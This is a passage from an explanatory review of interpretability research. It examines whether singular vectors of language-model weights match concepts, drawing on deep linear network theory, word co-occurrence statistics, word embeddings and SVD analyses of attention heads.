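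| Pattern across canary, salmon, oak, rose | What it separates | Eigenvalue | Singular value | Time to half strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | Nothing: all four items share it | 7 | 2.65 | 1.9 |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | Animals from plants | 3 | 1.73 | 2.8 |
| (1, −1, 0, 0) | Canary from salmon | 1 | 1 | 4.6 |
| (0, 0, 1, −1) | Oak from rose | 1 | 1 | 4.6 |

The network thus first learns what all living things have in common, then how animals differ from plants, and finally the differences within each category. With a single matrix, all four modes would reach half strength at 0.7.

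Each left singular vector describes the same distinction in terms of properties. The vector for animals against plants has entries of +0.58 for moving, −0.58 for having roots, +0.29 each for flying and swimming, −0.29 each for bark and petals, and 0 for growing. Someone could correctly name the distinction from these values alone, much as researchers name singular vectors from lists of tokens.

The pattern holds for larger hierarchies too. Saxe and colleagues generated properties by passing each one down a family tree, with a small chance of reversing it at every branch. They proved that the singular vectors of such data follow the branches of the tree and that broader distinctions have larger singular values. If every branch splits the same number of ways, the time needed to learn a level grows exponentially with its depth.

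Other kinds of data give singular vectors that are harder to name. If the items lie on a ring, like the days of the week, the singular vectors are waves around the ring, starting with the longest. The waves describe the ring accurately, but no single wave corresponds to a particular day.

### Contrasts between groups

None of the four singular vectors above represents a single concept. The vector that separates animals from plants describes plants as much as animals. The concept "animal", written as (1, 1, 0, 0), is an equal mixture of that vector and the one shared by all four items, and has a cosine of 0.71 with each. "Canary" is a combination of three of the four vectors.

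Researchers found a similar pattern in GPT-2, where some singular vectors had a theme at each end, such as fire at one and ice at the other. In the theory, learning a hierarchy normally produces vectors with two opposite themes.

The last two modes have the same singular value, so the SVD could equally well return (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1). The first of these groups the canary with the oak and the salmon with the rose. Training doesn't separate the two modes either, because they grow at the same rate. A person would choose the contrast "canary minus salmon", but neither the SVD nor training singles it out.

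Saxe and colleagues gave the canary and the rose one more property, such as being brightly coloured. The eigenvalues of the overlap matrix become 8.2, 3, 1.8 and 1. The third vector now contrasts the canary and rose with the salmon and oak, and the fourth contrasts the canary and oak with the salmon and rose. No vector separates only the canary from the salmon any more, even though the salmon's properties haven't changed. Any weight on the extra property, however small, would cause this regrouping, because the two singular values were equal before.

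Ties like this are common in a regular hierarchy. A balanced tree with two branches at every split and 1,024 items at the bottom has 512 equal singular values for its finest distinctions. Only the singular vector shared by all items and the one for the first split are individually fixed. Real data would break the ties, but small chance variations in the data could determine which singular vectors result.

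### Stages and false beliefs in children

Saxe and colleagues developed the theory to explain how children learn about the world. Children generally learn broad distinctions before fine ones, and their understanding can stay the same for a long time and then change abruptly. The S-shaped curves reproduce both patterns. A nonlinear network in earlier research learned similar categories in the same order, which suggests the order doesn't depend on the network being linear.

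The theory also explains why children sometimes believe things that nobody has taught them, such as that worms have bones. In the four-item network, the correct prediction for whether a salmon flies is 0. The mode shared by all items contributes 0.25, because one item in four flies. The mode for animals against plants raises the total to 0.5, because half the animals fly. The mode that separates the canary from the salmon subtracts 0.5, but the network learns it last, so the prediction rises to about 0.43 before it falls to 0. The total error over all items and properties still falls throughout training. A network with a single matrix never makes this kind of temporary mistake.

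A similar calculation describes how far the network extends a new fact. Suppose it learns that canaries have a new property, while its existing weights stay fixed. If it has learned only the mode shared by all items, it predicts the property at full strength for all four items. Once it can tell animals from plants, it still predicts the property at full strength for the salmon, but at only 21 per cent for the plants. By the end of training, the figures are 37 per cent for the salmon and 14 per cent for the plants. Children's generalisations also tend to narrow with age.

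These matches to known findings are qualitative, so they don't establish that children learn by this mechanism. A partly trained network can have clean, correctly labelled singular vectors and still make false predictions, because it hasn't yet learned the other singular vectors that correct those predictions.

### How strong a category must be

Some groups of things make better categories than others. Dogs have many properties in common, while red things that can't swim have few. Saxe and colleagues define a measure of this, called category coherence, for a category hidden in random data:

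coherence = (p − q)² / (q(1 − q)) · K_oK_f / √(N_oN_f).

The dataset has N_o objects and N_f properties, and the category consists of K_o of the objects and K_f of the properties. Members have each of the category's properties with probability p, and every other object-property pair occurs with probability q. For large datasets, random-matrix theory gives a sharp threshold at a coherence of 1. At or below this threshold, the singular vectors have no overlap with the category, so the network doesn't learn it. Above it, the overlap increases steadily with coherence.

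Saxe and colleagues call the threshold "strikingly permissive". In a dataset of 1,000 objects and 1,600 properties, a category of 40 objects and 40 properties passes it if p is 0.4 and q is 0.1, with a coherence of 1.26. They conclude that a network can learn such a category easily. But by their formula, the cosine between the learned property vector and the ideal one is only 0.43. A cosine of 0.9 would take about 89 objects and 89 properties. A category can therefore be coherent enough to detect in a singular vector even if the vector doesn't match it closely.

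For categories in a hierarchy, the paper uses the singular value as the measure of coherence. In the simple family tree, the broadest categories always have the largest singular values. But if the members of different categories have opposite properties, a middle level can have the largest. This may help explain why people call a robin a "bird" more readily than an "animal" or a "robin".

### How a concept comes to have one direction

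The theory so far covers contrasts between items, but the linear representation hypothesis also requires a concept to keep the same direction in different contexts. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) derived exact solutions for how training produces this consistency.

Yang and colleagues consider two concepts, shape (square or circle) and colour (red or blue). The difference between the average activations for red squares and red circles gives one direction for shape, and the same difference for blue objects gives another. They call the cosine between these two directions "abstraction". If the cosine is 1, shape meets the definition of a linear concept that Park, Choe and Veitch proposed.

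Their basic model is a linear network with one hidden layer. They assume that its output matrix is always the best one for the current hidden layer, as if it learned much faster than the rest. They also assume that exchanging squares with circles, or red with blue, leaves the similarities between examples unchanged. This symmetry splits the similarities into fixed modes, including one for shape, one for colour and one for their combination, which sets red squares and blue circles against the other two classes. Let ν be the strength of the combination mode divided by that of the shape mode. The cosine is then (1 − ν)/(1 + ν), and at the end of training it is

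(1 − √(ν_xν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_xν_y)),

where ν_x describes the inputs and ν_y the correct outputs. If ν_x is 0.5 and ν_y is 0.08, for instance, the cosine is 0.33 in the inputs, 0.85 in the correct outputs and 0.67 in the trained hidden layer. With six hidden layers instead of one, it would reach 0.81 in the last of them. It is exactly 1 if the combination mode is missing from either the inputs or the correct outputs.

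The cosine can also rise above its final value during training. If the starting weights are small enough, it comes very close to 1 and stays there so long that it would look permanent in any training run of ordinary length. Jiang and colleagues proved that concept directions become parallel in the limit of long training. The newer solutions show that, in a different simplified model, these directions can become nearly parallel early on and then become less aligned.

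However, these solutions don't explain why singular vectors would match concepts, because the match is one of their assumptions. The symmetry assumption makes shape and colour separate modes before training begins, and the equations describe only how the strengths of the modes change.

Yang and colleagues then added nonlinear functions to a hidden layer of unlimited width. They proved that both types they studied, leaky ReLU and a smooth S-shaped function, never raise a positive cosine and generally lower it. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, also makes the result depend more on the inputs. Under some further assumptions, if the combination mode is stronger than the shape mode in the inputs, the cosine is no longer guaranteed to be 1 even when the correct outputs contain no combination mode.

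They tested the main predictions on small image-recognition networks, using pictures of coloured shapes. As predicted, larger starting weights lowered the highest cosine reached during training, deeper networks ended with a higher cosine, and the cosine rose from layer to layer. Recordings from macaques also showed higher cosines in a later visual area than in an earlier one.

Yang and colleagues tested the prediction on a language model, Gemma 4 E2B, using 18 pairs of languages, such as English and Spanish, with 80 translated word pairs for each. They replaced the nonlinear function in the MLP just before the final activations with one that leaves its input unchanged. The cosine rose for all 18 language pairs. Probes trained on some words and tested on others did at least as well as before for 17 of the language pairs, and average accuracy rose by about one percentage point. The higher cosine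 supports the prediction about nonlinear functions, although the replacement also changes the MLP's output in other ways that could have raised it. The experiment doesn't test the account of how the directions form during training.

### What changes in a transformer

Within a transformer, the OV matrix of an attention head is probably the closest match to a deep linear network, because it is a product of two matrices with nothing nonlinear between them. But the input it receives depends on the head's attention pattern, and the output it should produce depends on later layers. Both change throughout training, so there is no fixed matrix C for the head to learn. An MLP is further from the theory because it includes a nonlinear function. Saxe and colleagues acknowledge that their linear model can't handle computations that depend on context, which are most of what a language model does.

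The inputs to a transformer layer are also strongly correlated. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* gives a version of the growth formula in which input variance affects a mode's final strength but not how fast it grows. That version assigns each mode a single input variance, so it works only if the inputs vary along the same directions as the modes. In general, a linear network that fits correlated inputs ends up with C times the inverse of the input correlation matrix, and this product usually has different singular vectors from C.

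Unequal frequencies cause a similar problem, and some words are thousands of times as common as others. If canaries appeared ten times as often as each of the other three items, the first direction to grow would be almost identical to the "canary" direction (cosine above 0.99), instead of the pattern shared by all four. This may be related to the finding that the first singular vector in GPT-2 often separates common tokens from rare ones.

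Transformers don't start from nearly zero weights either, as the range of singular values for an untrained BERT matrix showed. So the modes may not start out separate, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the individual matrices share the singular vectors of the data. Most language models are also trained with the optimiser Adam, which rescales each weight's update separately and so treats some directions differently from others. *Compositionality and systematicity* points out that a hidden layer with n neurons can learn only the n strongest modes, so weaker distinctions would be missing.

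Perhaps the largest difference is in what the network learns to predict. Saxe and colleagues supply a table of properties that already contains the categories, while a language model predicts the next token of a text. Yang and colleagues note that next-token targets are noisier than hand-made labels, though structure in the inputs may make up for this. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* argues that supervised theories of hierarchy don't apply to models that learn from raw text, because those theories leave out the statistics of the text.

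## From word co-occurrence to the spectrum of embeddings

Language models train on raw text, which doesn't come with a list of the properties of things like canaries and oaks. The nearest substitute is a table of how often words occur together. Such a table has singular vectors, and for some simple models researchers have proved that training copies those vectors into the weights.

### Latent semantic analysis

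Latent semantic analysis, which dates from 1990, starts from a table with a row for each word and a column for each document. It takes the SVD of the table and keeps only the terms with the largest singular values. Each word then has a short vector, and words with similar vectors tend to have related meanings. Three tiny documents are enough to show why:

| Word | Document 1 | Document 2 | Document 3 |
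|---|---|---|---|
| car | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| truck | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| engine | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| rose | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| petal | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The singular values are 1.73, 1.41 and 1. The first left singular vector has entries of 0.82 for "engine", 0.41 each for "car" and "truck", and 0 for the other words. The second has 0.71 each for "rose" and "petal". A reader would label these two vectors "vehicles" and "flowers".

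"Car" and "truck" never appear in the same document, but both appear with "engine". Their entries differ only in the third singular vector, where "car" has 0.71 and "truck" has −0.71. If we keep only the first two terms of the SVD, we drop that vector, and the two words get identical vectors. This is how the method finds related words that never occur together.

### Pointwise mutual information and word2vec

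Raw counts give too much weight to common words, since "the" occurs near almost everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(i, j) = log(P_ij / (P_i P_j)).

Here P_ij is the probability that a randomly chosen pair of nearby words consists of i and j, and P_i and P_j are the probabilities of each word on its own. Suppose two words each have a probability of 1 in 1,000. By chance they would make up one pair in a million. If they actually make up one pair in 100,000, the ratio is 10 and the PMI is 2.3, using natural logarithms. A PMI of zero means that the words occur together as often as they would by chance.

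Word2vec, released in 2013, learns a vector for each word by training to distinguish real pairs of nearby words from random pairs, with k random pairs for every real one. Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that, if the vectors have enough dimensions, the dot product between a word's vector and a neighbouring word's vector converges to PMI(i, j) − log k. Word2vec therefore factors a table of these shifted PMI values without computing the table itself.

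This result doesn't yet connect embeddings to singular vectors. An embedding usually has a few hundred dimensions for tens of thousands of words, so it can't reproduce the whole table, and the best approximation under word2vec's loss may differ from the SVD's. Different coordinates can also give the same dot products, as with the query and key matrices of an attention head.

### What an embedding learns, and in what order

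Karkada, Simon and colleagues filled much of this gap in 2025 with an approximate version of word2vec whose training they could solve. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, review the result. Running word2vec is roughly the same as using gradient descent to make WWᵀ as close as possible to a table M, where W has one row per word and

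M_ij = (P_ij − P_iP_j) / (½(P_ij + P_iP_j)).

M is nearly equal to the PMI when two words occur together about as often as chance predicts. If they occur together 1.5 times as often as chance predicts, for example, the PMI is 0.405 and M is 0.400. But M is always between −2 and 2, while the PMI of two words that never occur together is minus infinity.

If the embedding has d dimensions, the best W consists of the d eigenvectors of M with the largest positive eigenvalues, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue. The left singular vectors of W are therefore eigenvectors of M. As with an unembedding matrix, people read these vectors as word lists to label directions, so in this model the lists come directly from a table of corpus statistics.

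When the weights start small and aligned with the eigenvectors, the embedding learns each eigenvector the way a deep linear network learns a mode, with the eigenvalue in place of the singular value. It therefore learns the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues first.

Two details make the match with word2vec less exact. First, WWᵀ can't have negative eigenvalues, but on Wikipedia about half of M's are negative. Second, word2vec uses one matrix for words and another for their neighbours, and a change to one can offset any invertible change to the other. Karkada and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by assuming that the second matrix starts as a rotated copy of the first. The singular vectors then match the eigenvectors of M, including those with large negative eigenvalues.

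### Analogies

The best-known pattern in word embeddings is the analogy. The vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is usually close to the vector for "queen". *Analogies Explained* (Allen and Hospedales, 2019) proved that embeddings which factor the PMI table have this property, up to explicit error terms. The proof doesn't depend on which eigenvectors the table has.

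Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, derive analogies from the eigenvectors. They describe each word by a list of two-valued attributes, such as royal or common and male or female. They assume that every combination of values is a word and that each attribute affects co-occurrence independently. In the simplest case, where both values of an attribute are equally common, the attribute multiplies the ratio P_ij/(P_iP_j) by 1 + s if the two words share a value and by 1 − s if they don't.

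Suppose s is 0.6 for royalty and 0.2 for gender. "King" and "queen" agree on royalty and differ on gender, so their ratio is 1.6 × 0.8 = 1.28. The ratios for all pairs of the four words form a 4 by 4 table, and their logarithms form the PMI table. Both tables have the same eigenvectors:

| Pattern across king, queen, man, woman | What it separates | Eigenvalue for the ratios | Eigenvalue for the PMI |
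|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | Nothing | 4 | −0.97 |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | Royal from common | 2.4 | 2.77 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | Male from female | 0.8 | 0.81 |
| (1, −1, −1, 1) | King and woman from queen and man | 0.48 | 0 |

The last pattern breaks the analogy, because "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives 1 − (−1) + 1 = 3 along it, while "queen" has −1. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, which removes the pattern and makes the analogy exact. Korchinski and colleagues prove this for any number of attributes of any strength.

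One test used Wikipedia text, a vocabulary of 10,000 words and a standard set of 19,544 analogies, such as "hand" is to "hands" as "rat" is to "rats". Embeddings made from the logarithms of the ratios did better at every size than those made from the ratios themselves. In simulations, the analogies also held when random noise was added to the table and when 85 per cent of the words were removed.

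In the four-word example, royalty and gender each have their own eigenvector, as the strongest claim about singular vectors requires. But this match depends on more conditions than the analogies do. If royalty and gender were equally strong, their eigenvalues would be tied and neither would have a fixed eigenvector. If one value of an attribute is rarer than the other, as royal words are surely rarer than non-royal ones, the eigenvectors generally combine several attributes even without a tie. Analogies hold in both cases because they only require the embedding to be a linear function of the attributes, plus a constant. So every analogy can hold even when no singular vector represents gender.

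Widespread ties between eigenvalues are unlikely, though. Korchinski and colleagues point out that the eigenvalues of the PMI table measured on Wikipedia vary widely. Some earlier theories of analogy instead assumed that word vectors spread evenly in all directions, which would make all the important eigenvalues equal.

### Seasons, months and maps

Some attributes, such as the time of year, have many values rather than two opposite ones. Karkada and colleagues study words that can be placed along a line, around a circle or on a map, and assume that how often two words occur together depends only on the distance between their positions. January and March should then occur together as often as June and August, after adjusting for how common each month's name is.

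The four seasons are the smallest useful case. Suppose that each season has a co-occurrence score of 3 with itself, 2 with the seasons next to it and 1 with the opposite season:

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Spring | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Summer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Autumn | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Each row is the row above it shifted by one place. Every matrix of this kind has waves as its eigenvectors:

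- (1, 1, 1, 1) is constant and has eigenvalue 3 + 2 + 1 + 2 = 8.
- (1, 0, −1, 0) rises and falls once a year. Multiplying it by the winter row gives 3 − 1 = 2, so its eigenvalue is 2.
- (0, 1, 0, −1) is the same wave a season later, also with eigenvalue 2.
- (1, −1, 1, −1) rises and falls twice a year and has eigenvalue 3 − 2 + 1 − 2 = 0.

To get the embedding, we scale each eigenvector to length 1 and multiply it by the square root of its eigenvalue. All four seasons have the same first coordinate, 1.41. In the next two coordinates, winter is at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1), so the seasons lie in order around a circle. The dot products reproduce the table. For example, the dot product of winter and summer is 1.41² − 1 = 1.

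None of these eigenvectors represents summer alone. The nearest one contrasts summer with winter, and it isn't uniquely determined, because it shares its eigenvalue with the contrast between spring and autumn. The SVD could equally well return (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1), and a reader might label the first of these "first half of the year". Real data would break the tie, but perhaps through a trivial difference in scores. If the scores for winter with spring and for summer with autumn rose from 2 to 2.1, these two mixed patterns would become the exact eigenvectors, with eigenvalues of 2.1 and 1.9.

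The embedding contains the concept of summer. Along the direction (−1, 0), summer scores 1, spring and autumn score 0, and winter scores −1, so a probe with a threshold of 0.5 would separate summer from the other seasons. The spectrum determines the plane containing that direction but doesn't single out the direction within it.

Twelve months around a circle have more waves than four seasons do, and the faster ones are weaker. Karkada and colleagues found that co-occurrence on Wikipedia falls off roughly exponentially with the time between two months. For an exponential with decay length σ, where the whole year has length 2, the wave with n cycles a year has an amplitude proportional to

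√(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²)).

If σ is 1, this gives 0.43 for one cycle a year and 0.22 for two. Projecting onto the leading two directions therefore gives a circle, and adding a third bends it into a saddle. Historical years lie on a line with two ends, so they form an open curve with ripples. Because the slow waves come first, a weighted sum of a few leading directions can recover a year or a latitude fairly well.

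The researchers looked for these shapes in embeddings made from 2.72 billion words of Wikipedia and in the activations of Google's language model Gemma 2 2B as it processed prompts such as "The month of the year is January". Both showed the circle of months and the curve of years from 1700 to 2020. For 48 American states, the leading directions in both varied slowly across the map, as predicted. But Gemma's first direction for the states was about spelling, since it responded strongly to names with two tokens, such as "New York" and "North Dakota", and the researchers left it out of the comparison.

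### Why the shapes survive missing data

Karkada and colleagues removed the data that seemed to cause the circle by setting the co-occurrence of every pair of months to chance level, so the table contained no information about which months go together. They then built a 1,000-dimensional embedding of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, except for "May", which they had left out when finding the leading directions because it has other meanings.

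Their explanation is that the use of many words depends on the time of year. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", while "beach" does the opposite. As few as ten strongly seasonal words restored the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not.

The mathematics supports this. If N words depend on the season, the eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to N, and so do the gaps between the eigenvalues for different frequencies. Removing the month pairs changes only 144 entries of the table, so by the Davis–Kahan theorem it barely moves the leading eigenvectors when N is large. The same argument suggests that a real model's singular vectors should be stable when they correspond to attributes that affect a large part of the vocabulary. When two waves share a frequency, their eigenvalues are equal however large N is, so only the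 plane they span is stable.

These tests looked for the leading directions among the vectors for the twelve months, which the researchers had chosen in advance, so they don't show that seasonal directions are singular vectors of the whole embedding matrix. An SVD of the full matrix covers seasons, gender, geography and everything else together. Karkada and colleagues prove that seasons and two-valued attributes keep separate eigenvectors if the two affect co-occurrence independently and every combination of season and attributes has a word. Real vocabularies don't meet the second condition, because many combinations, such as a royal, plural August, have no word.

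### Trees of concepts

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* applies the same method to categories such as "animal" and "bird", which form a hierarchy. It uses WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns by how general they are, and measures distance as the number of steps between two words in the hierarchy. Words closer together, such as "tree" and "plant", should have a higher value of M than words further apart. On Wikipedia, the average value of M fell with distance along the curve 1.967·e^(−1.235·distance).

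We can apply this curve to a tree with "organism" at the top and "plant" and "animal" below it. The values are 1.97 for a word with itself, 0.57 for a word and its parent, and 0.17 for "plant" with "animal". The eigenvectors of the resulting table are:

| Organism | Plant | Animal | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 2.86 |
| 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 1.80 |
| 0.74 | −0.47 | −0.47 | 1.24 |

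The first eigenvector covers the whole family, the second contrasts the two branches, and the third contrasts the general word with the specific ones. The researchers prove that larger trees follow the same pattern, provided that every word branches in two and M is positive and always falls with distance. Each eigenvector can then either depend only on how general a word is or split one branch of the tree in two. Among the strongest splits, broad ones come before narrow ones.

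Deep linear networks gave much the same eigenvectors, but their table of properties already contained the categories, whereas here the categories come from ordinary text. The problem with ties also occurs here, because splits at the same level have equal eigenvalues.

Because of these ties, the researchers compared whole subspaces instead of single eigenvectors. They drew up to 5,000 trees of 15 words for each of 21 starting words, including "organism" and "cognition", and measured how much the leading k eigenvectors predicted by the theory overlapped with those of the actual word vectors. The overlap was well above the level for shuffled words, both in embeddings made from Wikipedia and in the unembedding matrix of Gemma 2B. With seven-word trees, which allowed 144 starting words, the overlap exceeded the shuffled level for most starting words.

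In the middle layers of Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap was above the shuffled level but far below the overlap for the unembedding vectors. The prompts were single words without context, which may have made the internal activations look less organised than in normal use. Either way, the result supports the theory mainly for the unembedding matrix, which connects directly to the vocabulary.

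### Predicting the next token

Word2vec treats text as a bag of nearby words, while a language model predicts the next token from everything before it. *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) works out which table replaces PMI for next-token prediction. The table has a row for each word and a column for each context in the training text. An entry is 1 if the word ever follows the context and 0 otherwise. Subtracting each column's average from its entries gives what the paper calls the data-sparsity matrix. In a vocabulary of four words, a context followed only by the first two has the column (1, 1, 0, 0), which becomes (½, ½, −½, −½).

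This table ignores frequency. If "birthday" follows "happy" 1,000 times and "truck" follows it once, both entries are the same. Frequency is left out because the researchers, like Jiang and colleagues, study the end of a very long training run. By then, the part of the scores that separates possible from impossible words has grown much larger than the finite part that encodes frequencies. Earlier work showed that the word and context vectors then line up with the singular vectors of the growing part. The data-sparsity matrix is a good proxy for the growing part, although researchers have proved this only for symmetric data.

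In a small dataset of sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is", the first singular vector of the data-sparsity matrix separated animals from plants. The second was harder to describe. It contrasted traits of mammals with traits of aquatic creatures among the animal contexts, and growth with reproduction among the plant contexts. A small transformer trained on such sentences learned to separate animals from plants by the twentieth pass through the data, and learned finer distinctions between the fortieth and the two hundredth. This order follows from the theory of deep linear networks when the loss is squared error, but only experiments support it for the loss that language models use.

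Zhao and Thrampoulidis call every singular vector a "concept", but they report that single vectors from more natural text were not interpretable. They used 1,000 words and 10,000 contexts from each of two collections, children's stories and Wikipedia articles. They found interpretable groups of words when they combined the signs of the first five to seven vectors. Past-tense verbs shared one combination, and other combinations grouped prepositions, names, months or numbers. They used the same method to find interpretable groups in GPT-2's unembedding matrix.

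Such groups suggest that the leading singular vectors together span a meaningful space. They are weak evidence that each vector is meaningful on its own, since rotating the axes within that space would produce new sign combinations that might be just as readable. The researchers also found past-tense verbs, names and numbers when they grouped the words with k-means, which uses only the distances between points and so doesn't depend on the axes. This suggests that finding readable groups doesn't require these particular singular vectors.

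The theory also assumes that the embedding has at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has words. Real language models have far fewer dimensions than that, and the researchers acknowledge that this case needs its own analysis.

### The first steps of training a transformer

The theories so far leave out attention. Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, derived formulas for all the weight matrices of a transformer near the start of training. Their model has several attention layers but no MLPs, and every word has a dimension to itself. The weights start at zero or close to it. The formulas combine three tables of corpus statistics:

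- The bigram mapping B records which words directly follow which. Its entry for words i and j is P(i)·(P(j|i) − 1/N), where P(j|i) is the probability that j comes next after i, and N is the size of the vocabulary.
- The interchangeability mapping, BᵀB, has large entries for pairs of words that tend to follow the same words, weighted by how common they are.
- The context mapping Φ records how often one word appears anywhere in the text before another.

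After s steps at learning rate η, the output matrix is approximately sηB. The value matrix in every layer is approximately ½s(s − 1)η²·ΦᵀBᵀ, which combines the wider context with the bigrams. The query–key matrix combines all three mappings, and its size is proportional to η⁴, so it develops most slowly. It comes to give more weight to earlier words that help predict the next one.

It follows from the first formula that the right singular vectors of the early output matrix are the eigenvectors of the interchangeability mapping. They pick out sets of words that can stand in the same place. In a collection of children's stories, the words most interchangeable with "happy" included "excited" and "proud", but also "sad" and "angry". A person would label that group "emotions", which correctly describes the role of the words but doesn't distinguish between opposites.

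Word frequency affects B far more than it affects PMI. Each row of B is weighted by P(i), so a word that makes up 5 per cent of the text gets a thousand times the weight of one that makes up 0.005 per cent. B also subtracts the same constant, 1/N, for every next word instead of that word's own frequency. Its leading singular vectors will therefore mostly show which words are common, as the first singular vector in GPT-2 does.

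Im and colleagues trained a three-layer model of this type on the children's stories, using the 3,000 most common words. At a learning rate of 0.005, the cosine between the predicted and actual weights never fell below 0.998 during the first 100 passes through the data. At ten times that rate, the cosine was still at least 0.9 after 30 passes and above 0.7 after 100. By then the loss had fallen to 5.35 from 8.00, the value for giving all 3,000 words equal probability.

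With three layers, texts of 200 tokens and a learning rate of 0.005, the conditions of the theorem hold for only the first five steps, but in the experiment the formulas remain accurate for much longer. However, a loss of 5.35 is still high, and a model at that stage has learned little beyond associations between words.

For a full-size model, Im and colleagues used Pythia-1.4B, whose developers published copies from many stages of training. It has MLPs and several heads per layer, so they couldn't compare its weights with the formulas directly. Instead, they compared the token similarities that each layer produces with those that the formulas predict. The agreement was very strong early in training in almost every layer, then weakened, starting with the layers closest to the input, as the model learned things that these statistics don't capture. Individual attention heads also diverged from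 one another, most quickly in the middle layer.

### Whether the spectrum shows anything but statistics

These theories make it possible to read a singular vector's themed word list as evidence only about the training text, and not about how the model handles the theme. The hierarchy paper gives the clearest example. It builds artificial embeddings from only the exponential curve and the WordNet tree, then applies the test that Park and colleagues used on language models. As in the language models, the step from a category to its subcategory is nearly perpendicular to the vector for the category. This pattern, which had seemed to show how models reason about categories, can therefore arise without any reasoning.

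On this reading, the eigenvectors reflect whatever makes words occur together, whether that is a shared meaning, a shared script or the interests of the people who wrote the text. Regularities unrelated to meaning should therefore leave the same kind of traces, and they do. Examples include the two-token state names in Gemma 2 2B and the clusters of old spellings in Gemma's unembedding matrix. The curve of historical years also has kinks at the two world wars, because Wikipedia has so many articles about them.

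A defender of the method can reply that co-occurrence may be a large part of meaning for a language model. The model learns only from text, so any association it learns between skiing and winter has to come from patterns in that text. Linguists have argued since the 1950s that words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts, and Im and colleagues present their formulas as a link to that tradition. The experiment with the missing months strengthens the reply. The circle remained because a single hidden variable, the time of year, affects thousands of words, and such a variable is a better candidate for a concept than a list of word pairs.

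The reply convincingly explains where the directions come from, and a model can still use directions that have a statistical origin. But the evidence that models use the circles of days and months came from Engels and colleagues, who intervened on running models. The spectrum of the embeddings couldn't have shown this, because it would have looked the same if later layers had ignored the circles.

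Pairwise counts also leave out much of what words mean. They can't distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", and they give "May" one vector for both the month and the verb. In Gemma 2 2B, when the prompt made clear that "May" was a month, the word's activation moved towards its proper place on the circle from layer to layer. The attention and MLP layers produce this shift, and their weights depend on more than which words occur together.

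## Attention heads: when singular vectors match features

The fourth premise is that a network computes with the directions a decomposition finds. Attention heads are the best place to test it, because a QK matrix compares two activations with no nonlinear step in between. The softmax, which turns a head's scores into attention weights that add up to 1, acts after this comparison.

### Copying and positive eigenvalues

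Early work on attention heads used eigenvectors. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues wanted a single number to measure whether a head copies tokens. In small models without MLPs, they multiplied a head's OV matrix by the embedding matrix on one side and the unembedding matrix on the other. The product has a row and a column for every token, and each entry is how much attending to one token raises the score of another. Because the product maps tokens to tokens, it doesn't depend on the coordinates of the residual stream.

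An eigenvector of this product with a positive eigenvalue is a weighted set of tokens that raises its own scores. Most eigenvectors have both positive and negative entries, so they usually represent two opposed sets, such as singular and plural words, and each set raises its own scores and lowers the other's. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones. In a one-layer model, however, the eigenvalues of 10 of the 12 heads suggested copying, as did the entries of the matrices. In slightly larger models, some heads copied a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words instead of particular tokens.

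Elhage and colleagues warned that positive eigenvalues are strong evidence of copying but not proof. For example, the matrix with rows (−1, −2) and (4, 5) has eigenvalues 1 and 3, yet attending to the first token lowers that token's own score by 1 and raises the other's by 4. This happens because the two eigenvectors, (1, −1) and (1, −2), are only 18 degrees apart. Singular vectors avoid this problem because they are always perpendicular, but singular values are never negative, so copying and deleting can't be distinguished by their sign. Telling them apart requires checking whether a term's read and write directions point the same way or opposite ways.

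### Channels between heads

Elhage and colleagues also proposed a "composition score" for how strongly a later head reads what an earlier head writes. The score is the size of the product of the two heads' matrices, divided by the product of their sizes. It worked in small models, but Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, found it too noisy in GPT-2 Small to identify heads known to work together. They solved this by splitting each matrix into the terms of its SVD and scoring the terms separately. For a single term the singular value cancels out, so the score measures only how strongly the later head responds to the direction the term writes.

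These heads carry out indirect object identification. In "When Ann and Tom met, Tom gave a book to", a duplicate-token head detects that "Tom" has occurred twice, inhibition heads pass this on, and a mover head then copies "Ann" instead of "Tom". One term of an inhibition head in layer 8 connected to the mover head more strongly than the inhibition head's other 63 terms, by five standard deviations. The duplicate-token head used two terms. Removing the best-connected term from a single inhibition head usually lowered the mover head's preference for the right name by 7 to 14 per cent.

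Merullo and colleagues then replaced an inhibition head's output with multiples of one singular vector. Depending on the multiple, the mover head attended less to either the first name or the second, whatever the names were. Using other singular vectors or randomly chosen heads did not have this effect. The vector thus encodes position in a list. Token projection would be unlikely to reveal this, because no group of words corresponds to a position.

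One direction was not enough for longer lists, but three together could point the mover head to different items. Setting these three directions by hand raised accuracy at naming the missing item from 64 to 86 per cent for lists of three objects. At around nine or ten objects, the regions of the three-dimensional space that represented different items became small and started to break up. The model's own accuracy was also poor on long lists.

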